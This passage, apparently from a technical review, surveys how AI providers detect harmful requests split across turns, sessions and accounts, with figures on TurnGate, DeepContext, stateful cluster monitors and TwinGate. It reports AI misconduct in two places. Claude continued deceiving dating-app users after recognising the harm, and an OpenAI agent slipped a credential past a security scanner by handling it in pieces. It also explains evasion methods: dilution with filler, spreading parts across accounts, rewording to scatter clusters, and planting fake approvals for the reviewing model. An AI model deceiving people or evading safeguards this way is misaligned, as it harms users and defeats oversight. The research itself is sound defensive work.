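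Signals about accounts can also help with harms unrelated to copying. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese studio running more than 20 dating apps. Claude played invented people on the apps, while the studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and used other companies' models for images and suggested replies, so no single AI provider handled the whole operation.

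Anthropic slightly overstates the case when it says that the deception was not visible from inside any exchange because the instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app. The instructions told Claude never to admit that it was automated and to deflect requests for video calls, and in a few sampled exchanges Claude's reasoning identified the harm before it continued anyway. But a legitimate companion app might give a model similar instructions when its users know they are talking to a machine. The advertising made this a fraud, and it did not appear in Claude's traffic. Most of the accounts were connected to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says that its general checks for account abuse often disrupt such accounts.

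### Counting the cases that companies miss

These reports include only cases that a company caught. In another study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration now distinguishes high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. That may be true of the banned accounts, but an attacker who divided the work well enough to seem innocent would be less likely to be banned, and so less likely to be in the data. The number of bans is also an unreliable measure of success, since it can rise because detection improved or because there was more abuse to detect.

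A company could estimate how many campaigns it misses by comparing its monitor's findings with outside tips. Suppose tips reveal 50 campaigns, 20 of which the monitor had already found on its own. The monitor's estimated recall, the share of all campaigns it finds, is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. If it found 100 campaigns altogether, the estimated total is 100 ÷ 0.4, or 250. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking some animals and checking how many turn up in a second catch. The company's calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, but both would tend to find the most conspicuous campaigns, so the real recall would probably be lower than 40% and the real total higher than 250.

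Staged attacks would give a more direct measurement. Anthropic knew who the testers in its computer-use traffic were, so it could count how many of them its monitor flagged and how many it missed. The result would still depend on how closely the testers imitated real attackers, especially patient ones who use many accounts.

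## 2025 to 2026: monitors that read a whole conversation or account

In 2025, researchers began to publish collections of staged attacks for testing monitors. One was DecomposedHarm, by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues. According to Pramod and colleagues, who reuse its tasks for AI agents, Chen's team took harmful goals from an earlier test set, rewrote each as a series of innocent-looking requests and had people check the results. The 582 harmful agent tasks have 3 to 13 requests each, with a median of 7. A label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. Another 583 tasks are harmless.

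Yueh-Han Chen's team designed sequential monitors to catch these attacks. Whenever a new request arrives, a language model checks whether all the user's requests so far, taken together, serve a harmful goal. The model needs only a written instruction, with no special training. The team also found that mixing unrelated harmless tasks into the attacks made them harder to recognise, as the earlier dilution calculation would predict.

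Later tests of this design produced conflicting results. Pramod and colleagues ran one of the team's instructions on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and it caught 94% of decomposition attacks with a false-positive rate below 10%. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, got much worse results from a monitor of the same kind. It missed 83% of attacks when run on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and 41% when run on GPT-5.2, where it also blocked 35% of harmless conversations.

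The two tests used different models and attacks, and the choice of harmless conversations probably matters too. Shen and colleagues built their harmless conversations from innocent questions that share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones, so they come close to matched benign requests. A monitor cannot do well on them just by noticing that a conversation is about explosives or hacking.

### Judging the answer as well as the request

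A monitor that reads only requests also misses the evidence in the model's answers. Two people can ask a model the same questions, and one may get general advice while the other gets a working procedure. Shen and colleagues therefore built TurnGate, which reads the conversation so far, the new request and the model's draft answer, then delivers the answer or replaces it with a refusal.

Let xₜ stand for everything TurnGate reads at turn t, including the draft answer, and let g be a harmful goal. Suff(xₜ, g) equals 1 if the information in xₜ is enough for a capable person to achieve g, and 0 if it is not. The closure turn is the first at which delivering the answer would give the user enough:

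t* = min{t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1}.

If the conversation never reaches that point, t* is infinite. Blocking at t* withholds the last piece needed for the harm, while blocking earlier refuses help that could not yet cause it. After t*, it is too late to withhold that piece.

To create training data for the monitor, Shen and colleagues took 400 harmful and 400 harmless starting questions about chemistry and cybersecurity, and an automated questioner held 20 conversations for each. In each of the 8,000 harmful conversations, an evaluator recorded the closure turn, when the conversation had supplied enough information. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on examples marked "pass" or "block" at every turn. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for letting earlier answers through and blocking at the closure turn, and to penalise it for blocking too soon, too late or in a harmless conversation.

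The table shows how several monitors performed on conversations that grew out of questions they had not trained on.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks blocked at t* | Attacks blocked early | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2 reading answers too | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
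| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate, first training stage only | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

Llama Guard missed nearly every attack even though it read the whole conversation and the draft answer, so giving a pointwise classifier more text does not turn it into an aggregate monitor. Access to the answers did not help GPT-5.2 much either. It blocked fewer harmless conversations than the sequential monitor but missed nearly twice as many attacks. Most of TurnGate's advantage therefore seems to come from training on labelled closure turns. Qwen3-4B did much worse when its training labels marked only whether a whole conversation was harmful, because it blocked most attacks too early and also blocked many harmless conversations.

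TurnGate blocks about one in six harmless conversations, far above the 1% that Sun and colleagues would allow for matched benign requests. These conversations were deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. TurnGate also performs worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. It missed 50% of cybersecurity attacks after training only on chemistry, compared with 21% after training on cybersecurity.

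In another test, the attacking program could back up after a refusal and try a different route. TurnGate let through 26% of attacks with one round of five attempts and just under 68% with five rounds, though the alternatives fared worse. TurnGate evaluates the conversation as the user received it, so a blocked attempt apparently doesn't make it more cautious about the next one.

### The harm window

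Pramod and colleagues also measure timing, but they look at what an agent does rather than what a user has learned. Their October 2026 benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts. Gemma 4 turned the DecomposedHarm tasks into full agent sessions, writing the agent's messages and simulating its tools' results. Another 582 transcripts have harmless requests mixed into the attacks, and in 1,644 the agent refuses partway through. The remaining 2,828 involve prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email.

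For each attack, the benchmark defines a harm window:

W = [E, O_exec].

E is the point where the agent first commits to anything harmful, and O_exec is the action that carries out the overall goal. For the password-stealing agent described earlier, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. The median window for decomposition attacks is ten messages.

Each monitor gives messages a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and its first flag is the first score that reaches the threshold. Ordinary recall counts attacks flagged at any point, while the interval score counts only attacks whose first flag falls inside the window. The table gives results for decomposition attacks with Gemma 4 as the monitor. AUC is again the chance that the monitor rates a random attack above a random harmless session, and both percentages allow a false-positive rate of up to 10%.

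| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole session, for the intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole session, for the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations from the session | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor in the first row is a pointwise screen, yet it catches 78% of the attacks. The agent usually explains its reasoning before it acts, so a single message may show much of what the user is working towards. Reading the whole session raises recall by about 17 percentage points (before rounding), which is less than one would expect if every step looked innocent.

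The sequential monitor in the second row separates attacks from harmless sessions best but places its first flag in the window least often. Nearly all its misplaced flags come too early, partly because the window opens only when the agent agrees to a harmful request. This monitor also scores the user's messages, so it often flags the request just before the agent agrees. The benchmark gives no credit for such a flag, although a provider might consider its timing ideal. When Pramod and colleagues adjusted for this, the monitor did about as well as the one that judges actions.

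Other early flags fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found one with nothing harmful in the session up to that point. Allowing a grace period of four messages before the window raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. One of Shen and colleagues' measures is more lenient, giving an early block partial credit in proportion to how close it comes to t*. A block at turn 3 of an attack that closes at turn 6 earns half a point on that measure and nothing in the interval score.

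An early flag still stops the attack, and the 10% limit on false positives already restricts how many harmless sessions are flagged. The main drawback is that the reviewer has little evidence to judge the flag by. Frequent early flags also suggest that a monitor is reacting to an alarming subject before there is evidence of a harmful plan, which would make it less reliable for honest users who work on that subject.

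The transcripts with refusals support this suspicion. In some of them, the agent does nothing wrong because it refuses just when it would otherwise have made its first harmful commitment. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions with most of the models tested. The sequential monitor usually gave the refusal itself a suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms, which is right for a monitor meant to stop an agent, because the agent has already stopped. But the user did ask for something harmful, and a monitor that builds up evidence about an account should record that request.

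The researchers chose each threshold for the interval score on the same data they used to report the results. Choosing it on separate data lowered Gemma's scores by about 12 percentage points on average. A language model also labelled the message where each window opens, and when a different model labelled 40 of the same transcripts, the labels matched only 67.5% of the time. Because the windows are so short, a small disagreement can turn a hit into a miss.

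A monitor can also miss attacks because of what it judges. On prompt injection, the sequential monitor's AUC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing, because the user's own requests are harmless, even in combination. The monitor that judged the agent's actions reached 0.985.

### What to keep from a long conversation

The monitor with the best interval score in the table works in two steps. A model first copies out the relevant passages, then rates only those. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied a similar split in *Paranoid Monitors* and found that it matters more as transcripts get longer.

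In their test, an agent reads someone's emails to find out what she owes her friends and then pays them. The researchers padded the transcripts with irrelevant searches to more than 50,000 tokens and added one of four violations. In one, the agent sends money to an address that differs from the right one by a single letter. In another, the agent itself decomposes a prohibited transfer of $9,500 into three payments of $3,100, so each payment passes on its own and only the three together break the rule.

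The monitor rates each transcript from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues define the suspicion gap as the average rating of the transcripts with a violation minus the average rating of their harmless counterparts. If the averages are 4.5 and 4.3, the gap is only 0.2, because the monitor gives high ratings to harmless transcripts too. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an ordinary monitor, the gap shrank to almost zero in the longest transcripts. It shrank most for violations whose evidence was scattered, including the split payments.

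Yang and colleagues then had a model read the whole transcript and write a neutral ledger of relevant facts, such as who received how much. A second model read only the ledger and gave the rating. For most of the violations, the gap in the longest transcripts rose above 1.5. The ledger also avoided refusals by Claude Haiku 4.5, which was willing to list transactions. When given the split payments in the ordinary way, that model refused to assess any transcript of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering.

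The comparison gave the ledger an advantage, though, because its first step had a separate instruction for each violation, pointing to the relevant kind of fact, while the ordinary monitor was told only to look for suspicious behaviour. A provider does not know in advance which facts an attack will depend on. A neutral list can also hide a pattern. Three payments look unremarkable in a ledger, and the second model sometimes rated them as less suspicious than it should have. Anthropic's summaries of computer use have the same weakness.

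Another approach keeps no text at all. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, wanted to avoid rereading the conversation at every message. If a conversation has 50 messages of 200 tokens each, a monitor that rereads everything each time processes 255,000 tokens in total, while one that reads each message once processes 10,000. DeepContext turns each user message into an embedding, eₜ, and uses it to update a fixed list of 2,048 numbers, the hidden state hₜ:

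hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ.

Here h̃ₜ is a proposed new state based on the latest message and the old state, and ⊙ multiplies vectors number by number. Each value in zₜ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the corresponding number in the state moves from its old value towards the proposed one. A classifier then estimates the risk from the hidden state and the latest embedding, so an openly harmful message can still raise an alarm by itself.

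The network learns from examples when to keep zₜ small, which preserves old evidence, and when to make it large. If one value in zₜ stayed at 0.1, about 12% of the original number would remain after 20 more messages (0.9²⁰). Harmless filler could therefore gradually erase the traces of an attack unless the network has learned to ignore it.

Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. It caught 83% of the jailbreaks, after 4.24 turns on average, and 86% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply about 28 false alarms, a false-positive rate of roughly 3.5%. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn. Llama Guard 4, a much larger model, caught 42% of the jailbreaks.

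The larger models did not do better on full conversations than on shorter excerpts. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.42 on full conversations and 0.51 on the last five turns, and two of the other three language models tested also scored higher on the last five turns. A short window helps such a model focus, but it also lets an attacker add turns until the evidence falls outside the window.

This test provides only limited evidence about decomposition. The developers work at Highflame, a company with a commercial interest in the method, and part of their training data is private. The attacks were jailbreaks, which tend to become more openly harmful as they go on because many lead a model gradually towards an answer it would normally refuse. Half the test attacks had seven turns or fewer. DeepContext also encodes only the user's messages, so it cannot detect whether the model provided anything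 useful.

According to *SpecGuard* (2026), another design, SafeDream, accumulates a learned estimate of safety from turn to turn, and G-Guard combines signs of intent across turns in a graph. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that only read more of the history missed the hidden task, and the only one that caught it tracked how suspicion built up.

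### Long-running agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor of this general kind in use, though only inside the company. OpenAI had given some of its staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model was persistent enough to look for ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. In one case, it got an access credential past a security scanner by handling the credential in pieces. OpenAI paused access and rebuilt the safeguards.

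The new monitor reviews the whole sequence of the agent's actions as it develops and looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

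Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It did not publish a recall figure or a false-positive rate. The comparison is approximate because the replays did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour. In the several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI observed no serious circumvention.

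This arrangement works because the user wants the agent to behave. In a decomposition attack, the user is the attacker and would tell the agent to carry on, so a monitor for misuse has to alert someone else, such as the provider's staff, who know much less about what the work is for.

### Questions that test uplift

Researchers testing a monitor that follows users across conversations need tasks that are clearly harmful and that an attacker could not complete without the guarded model. Brown and colleagues found in 2025 that existing tests rarely met both conditions. Weak models without safeguards could already do many of the tasks, and two Claude models refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in one leading set about dangerous subjects. If a leading model will answer a question directly, an attacker has no reason to disguise the question, and it is unclear why a monitor should flag it.

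Their benchmark measures uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share that an attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and r_weak is the share that a weak, unguarded model completes alone.

To find suitable questions, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions to make them more dangerous, which produced 4,800 candidates. They then applied three filters to find the biology questions:

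| Filter | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Several capable models that did not refuse all gave the same answer | 4,042 |
| Claude models with safety training refused to answer | 1,227 |
| Weak models answered wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 |

Some cybersecurity questions also remained. Decomposing the biology questions produced substantial uplift, even with models that refused nearly all of them when asked directly.

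The last filter keeps only questions that weak models get wrong, so r_weak is low by design. The uplift therefore shows that a guarded model can help where an attacker needs help, but not how often real attackers need that help. The comparison is with a weak model alone, so it leaves out the attacker's other resources. Nobody checked the answers in a laboratory. Brown and colleagues treat an answer as correct if the capable models agree on it, but models with similar training can make the same mistake.

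### A buffer for each account

The remaining problem is how to monitor a user whose history is too long to reread. Brown and colleagues first tried a rolling window, which gives a classifier the user's most recent requests, always fewer than 100. This worked well when about half the requests belonged to an attack, but it failed when the attacker sent many harmless requests in between, because these pushed earlier parts of the attack out of the window.

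Their alternative keeps the most suspicious requests, however old they are. A version of Llama Guard trained on examples of the same attacks scores each request as it arrives. For each user, the system stores the m highest-scoring requests in a buffer, sorted by score. When a new request arrives, a second model reads the whole buffer, looks for a pattern of misuse and labels the user harmful or benign. The system denies later requests from users labelled harmful. In the tests, simulated users had sent between 10 and 400 requests, and the buffer held up to 30 of them.

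A rough calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a user has sent 400 requests, eight of which are parts of an attack spread evenly through the history. The trained Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.76 on single requests. If scores follow a bell curve, this means attack requests average about one standard deviation above harmless ones. On average, the 30 highest-scoring requests would then include between two and three of the eight parts, compared with 0.6 for the 30 most recent requests.

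The improvement depended on the model that read the buffer. With the trained Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 for single requests to 0.79 for users. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Although the larger model judged single requests less accurately, it was better at identifying what several of them had in common. The method requires fairly little extra storage and computation, since it stores a few requests per user and adds one call to the second model for each new request.

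Filler still weakened it, and the false-positive rate rose considerably for every classifier that Brown and colleagues tested as the share of harmless requests grew. The calculation suggests why, since even a buffer weighted towards suspicious requests would hold about 27 innocent ones. A more basic limitation is that a pointwise screen selects what goes into the buffer, so the better an attacker disguises a part, the less likely the second model is to read it. In the extreme case, where the parts are identical to matched benign requests, the first model's scores contain no information and the buffer is a random sample of the user's history.

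The AUC also doesn't measure whether the monitor flags harmful users before they have all the answers they need. It measures only how well the monitor ranks them above benign users. A test with closure turns, like those of Shen and colleagues, would show how many answers the buffer lets through before it flags the user.

The method depends on the provider being able to trace a person's requests to one account. If the attacker in the example sent each of the eight parts from a different account, no buffer would hold more than one part, and the second model could not combine them unless the provider joined evidence across accounts.

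## 2026: linking evidence across accounts in real time

To catch an attacker who sends each part of an attack from a different account, a provider has to compare requests from accounts with no visible connection. Clio's clustering does this for a batch of past conversations, but a monitor meant to stop an attack has to do it before each answer goes out. In May 2026, Brown and colleagues published an online stateful monitor that does this for AI agents.

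They first built an attack to test it on. A weaker model supervises the attack, gives narrow tasks to copies of the more capable GPT-5.2 in separate contexts, and combines the results. On ten hard cybersecurity exercises, the supervisor, gpt-oss-120b, solved none alone and about 37% with GPT-5.2's help when it disguised the tasks as ordinary engineering work. Without the disguise it solved 40%, so disguising the tasks lowered its success rate only slightly. A stronger supervisor, GLM-5, solved 90% both alone and with GPT-5.2's help on disguised tasks. The guarded model, GPT-5.2, therefore helped only an attacker without a strong model of their own.

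A standard monitor, which judges each context by itself, could take more than twice as many actions to detect these distributed attacks as to detect earlier kinds. On average, it caught attacks contained in a single context while they were still gaining access to the target, but the distributed attacks could carry out essentially the whole exploit before it detected them.

### One request through the monitor

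Suppose an account asks a coding agent to explain what a program sends over the network. The online monitor handles the request, xₜ, in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score, sₜ, between 0 and 1.
2. The system computes an embedding of the same text, eₜ.
3. The request joins the cluster with the most similar centre and shifts that centre slightly, or starts a new cluster if the similarity is below a set threshold.
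4. The system stores the text and its score in the cluster's buffer, which discards duplicates and ranks its contents by suspicion.
5. If the request or the cluster looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the new request with the k most suspicious earlier contexts and decides whether to allow it. If neither does, the system allows the request without this review.

A new request can trigger the review if its score is high but not high enough for outright refusal. Evidence accumulated in the cluster can also trigger it, if the k highest scores add up to more than a threshold and k earlier contexts each exceed a minimum score.

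For example, suppose k is 3, the threshold for the sum is 1.5 and the minimum score is 0.3. If the cluster already holds contexts from three other accounts with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the scores add up to 1.6, so the system sends the new request for review even if its own score is only 0.2. A cluster with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 has a larger sum but would not qualify, because 0.1 is below the minimum. This rule prevents one or two alarming contexts from putting everyone else in the cluster under review.

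The reviewing model receives a summary of the cluster and excerpts from the stored contexts, each labelled with its score and session. It is instructed to check first whether the evidence comes from one session or several, and to give more weight to harmful steps that recur across sessions. It is also instructed not to refuse a request merely for mentioning software vulnerabilities or security competitions. Its decision applies only to the new request.

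### Why comparing with cluster centres is cheaper

Let N be the number of past transcripts, M the number of clusters and d the number of values in each embedding. Regrouping all the transcripts whenever a request arrives takes work proportional to dN², according to Brown and colleagues. Comparing the request with every past transcript takes work proportional to dN. Their monitor compares it only with the cluster centres, at a cost per request of

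Tₜ = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qₜC.

The O(1) term is the computation for the standard monitor, which does not depend on how much history the system has stored. dM covers the comparisons with the centres, and M log M covers sorting the results. C is the computation for the language-model review, and qₜ is 1 if the request goes to review and 0 otherwise.

With 100,000 past transcripts, 500 clusters and 1,000 values per embedding, the approximate amounts of work are:

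| Method | Operations for one new request |
|---|---|
| Regroup all transcripts | 10 trillion |
| Compare with every transcript | 100 million |
| Compare with every cluster centre | 504,500 |

Comparing with the cluster centres takes about 200 times less work than comparing with every transcript. This reduction depends on the number of clusters staying much smaller than the number of transcripts, and varied traffic creates more clusters. In the researchers' tests, the amount of stored data grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

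The review is the slow step, so the system has to use it rarely. If a review takes three seconds and 1% of requests need one, the average delay is 0.03 seconds, though an affected user still waits all three seconds. In the tests, about 99% of requests took little longer than they did with the standard monitor alone, and reviews caused most of the delay in the slowest 1%.

Giving a language model the whole history would be expensive and may not work well even when the history fits in its context window. Azarafrooz (2026) tested this in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* on two sets of 54 scenarios. The first set surrounded the attacks with harmless material, and the second also softened their wording so that some attacks were invisible in any single session. A model that read every message in order lost about half its recall from the first set to the second, although the text was well within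 its context window. Recall fell about as much for a model that judged each session separately. When the same model read only a buffer of 50 selected fragments, its recall held up, and it did better than the others on both sets.

The test was small and used only Claude models. Its author, who works at Intrinsec AI, describes it as a first characterisation of the problem. The results support reading a selection but do not show which selection method is best.

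Azarafrooz also points out that frequently reordering the buffer makes each review take more computation, because a language model can reuse its earlier work on a text only if the beginning has not changed. Brown and colleagues' monitor ranks contexts by suspicion, so it would have to redo some of this work whenever a new context reached the top, but this matters less if reviews are rare.

### Results on simulated traffic

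Brown and colleagues inserted distributed attacks at random into recordings of AI agents doing ordinary software and web tasks. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. Harmless conversations outnumbered attack conversations by 10 to 1 in some streams and 100 to 1 in others. Both the standard monitor and the stateful one used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, so the comparison isolates the effect of sharing evidence between contexts.

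| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, set to match that recall | 85.0% | 9.01% |

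The last two rows show the largest practical difference. To catch 85% of campaigns in the larger stream, the standard monitor had to disrupt more than twice as many harmless conversations.

The researchers also counted how many harmful steps an attacker completed before the monitor refused one. At the more sensitive setting, the stateful monitor reduced the count for the slowest detections (apparently the 99th percentile) by about 32%, from 37.2 steps to 25.4. The standard monitor caught only 68.3% of campaigns in that comparison. A missed campaign counts as its full length, so part of the improvement comes from catching more campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner.

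Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table does not show this clearly, because recall improves by 6 to 12 percentage points in the smaller stream and about 11 in the larger one, at different false-positive rates. But the narrowing is likely, because harmless contexts dilute a cluster just as they dilute one user's buffer.

Suppose the model reads the ten highest-scoring contexts in a cluster that contains five parts of an attack. The scores of those parts average one standard deviation above those of harmless contexts. If scores follow a bell curve and the cluster also contains 100 harmless contexts, the ten will include about 1.7 parts of the attack on average. With 1,000 harmless contexts, they will include about 0.45, so the model will often see no part of the attack except the new request.

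### Testing by attackers

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. They could see the suspicion scores and the cluster assigned to each request. They worked on exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve and weaker models generally could not, so a successful attack would reflect real uplift.

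The testers found that superficial changes in wording could scatter an attack's requests across neighbouring clusters and delay the review. Brown and colleagues responded by assigning each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. A wider search can recover scattered evidence but also brings in more unrelated material.

Ambiguous contexts also stayed in the clusters' memory for too long, which caused many false alarms about innocent users. The final version removes duplicates, ranks the remaining contexts by how suspicious they are, and shows the reviewing model only the top few.

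Some testers tried to mislead the reviewing model by planting false evidence, such as invented approvals, in the text it would read. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions in which the attacker split a task within one conversation. It is hard to predict detection rates in a live service from these results because the testers faced changing versions of the monitor and could clear its memory of their activity.

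The monitor also unexpectedly helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, which do not split up the task. People who try to jailbreak a model usually try many variations, and the testers reused theirs even after changing identities. A single variation could pass as a normal request for code review, but the reviewing model was given several together. The monitor flagged both jailbreaks and distributed attacks more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Additional text within one conversation raised the flagging rate only for the first few thousand tokens.

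### How far the results apply to real traffic

Attacks were far more common in these tests than they are likely to be on a commercial service. One of the larger streams had 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse something in about 400 of the harmless conversations. Even if it also refused something in every attack conversation, about 60% of the affected conversations would be harmless.

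If only one in 100,000 conversations belonged to an attack, 10 million conversations would include 100 from attacks, and the same false-positive rate would disrupt about 147,000 harmless ones. That rate is also about three times the 0.5% that Sun and colleagues allow for unrelated traffic. A provider would need a much stricter threshold, and Brown and colleagues' published figures do not show how much of the stateful monitor's advantage would remain at the resulting lower false-positive rate.

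The harmless conversations were also fairly easy to distinguish from the attacks. The test policy prohibited the security exercises and allowed ordinary software work, so a judge could often tell them apart by subject. A security firm whose staff test clients' systems from several accounts would be harder to judge, because its requests would share a subject and a purpose. The reviewing model's instructions state that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

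Ordinary users also act in groups. Students with the same homework deadline ask about the same problems, and a company may run one script from several accounts. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied how this affects the detection of groups of accounts jointly collecting answers to train a rival model. Khilar developed monitors using about a million real chat messages and ran a final test on 17 later weeks of traffic. A group stood out only if its requests were more distinctive than those of the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week.

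In the final test, the monitors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. However, the 50 attacking accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, while they would make up only 0.05% on a service with 100,000 active accounts. In earlier experiments where attackers held at most 2.5% of the accounts, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended 1%.

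That failure occurred because the monitor no longer picked out the right accounts to judge. In experiments with populations pooled from different weeks, the complete group of attacking accounts remained suspicious enough to cross the threshold at every population size. This is relevant to Brown and colleagues' design because a language model that reviews clusters depends on the same kind of selection. One of Khilar's monitors also raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks when innocent groups used 3 or 10 accounts to run a standard mathematics test.

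These results concern model copying, and Khilar's monitors use weekly statistics without a language model to review the evidence, so the 2.5% figure does not directly apply to cyberattacks. The study found similar content more promising for finding the rest of a campaign once some of its accounts are known. A search based on requests from 30% of a campaign's accounts recovered 96% to 100% of the whole group. This test assumed that the investigator knew the campaign's size, and it used thresholds set on the test data. Still, it suggests that after linking a few accounts through payments or network addresses, a provider could use those accounts' requests to look for the rest.

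### TwinGate: matching by purpose

Brown and colleagues' monitor can miss an attack whose parts have little content in common, as in the job fraud. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an embedding model to place requests close together when they serve the same harmful goal, even if their subjects differ. Their system uses no account names, network addresses or session records, and treats all traffic as one anonymous stream.

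The researchers built a dataset of about 3.62 million requests. It includes 603,842 standalone harmless requests, along with the parts of about 250,000 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful ones. The same three language models split both the harmful and harmless tasks, so TwinGate could not identify attacks by a splitting model's writing style alone. The researchers kept a harmful task only if an automated check gave the combined answers its highest rating for harm and usefulness. They put all the parts of each task in the same portion of the data, so the final test used only goals absent from training.

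The training method, asymmetric contrastive learning, pulls the parts of one harmful task together and pushes other requests away. Let zᵢ be the embedding of a harmful request and P(i) the other requests in the training batch that serve the same goal. The training minimises

Lᵢ = −(1 ÷ |P(i)|) × Σₚ log[exp(zᵢ · zₚ ÷ τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ ÷ τ)].

The first sum covers every p in P(i), and the second covers every request j in the batch except i. The product zᵢ · zₚ measures similarity, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

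Suppose a batch contains one partner for request i and two harmless requests, and τ is 0.5. If the partner's similarity is 0.2 and each harmless request's is 0.6, the fraction inside the logarithm is about 0.18 and the loss is 1.70. If training raises the partner's similarity to 0.9 and lowers each of the others to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34.

The method is asymmetric because it applies this formula only to harmful requests. Harmless requests appear in the second sum, so training pushes them away from the harmful ones but never pulls them towards each other. When Sun and colleagues clustered the harmless tasks the same way as the harmful ones, performance collapsed. They also included each complete harmful goal in the training data, to give its dissimilar parts a common point to move towards. Leaving these goals out made the results substantially worse. The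 test traffic never included the complete goals, since a real attacker would not send them.

### How TwinGate decides

TwinGate stores two embeddings of every request, one from the trained model and one from an ordinary model that reflects the literal meaning. When a request arrives, TwinGate first uses the ordinary embedding to look for an earlier request that means nearly the same thing. If it finds one, it repeats the decision it made for that request. This keeps common harmless questions from forming a cluster that looks like an attack.

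If the request is new, TwinGate uses the trained embedding to find the earlier request with the most similar purpose. It blocks the new request if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The first part of an attack normally gets through because there is no earlier related request to compare it with.

In the main test, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a related test with one version of each attack, the first block came at position 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received about 1.65 answers. Requiring two similar earlier requests before blocking, instead of one, lowered recall from 77% to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

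A version of the sequential monitor from Yueh-Han Chen's team achieved fairly competitive recall but wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. The team designed the monitor for a single user's conversation, so it is at a disadvantage on a stream that mixes requests from unrelated users.

TwinGate is fast because its two embedding models are small. On a server with four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, and 99% of decisions took less than 0.3 seconds. The larger language-model filters handled at most about 200 requests per second. A service can run the check while its main model processes the request, so users may notice little or no delay.

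Memory is a tighter limit. One processor could hold about 6 million past requests, and the slowest decisions took more than 0.84 seconds when the researchers stored 7 million. At 1,700 requests per second, 6 million arrive in just under an hour, so an attacker could wait until the earlier parts of an attack were no longer stored. Sun and colleagues therefore merge similar old requests into one entry and remove the entries that have gone longest without a match. Detection held up when the memory was a quarter the size of the total traffic, even with the parts of each attack spaced as far apart as possible, but it became much worse at a tenth. A quarter of one day's traffic at 1,700 requests per second would still be about 37 million entries.

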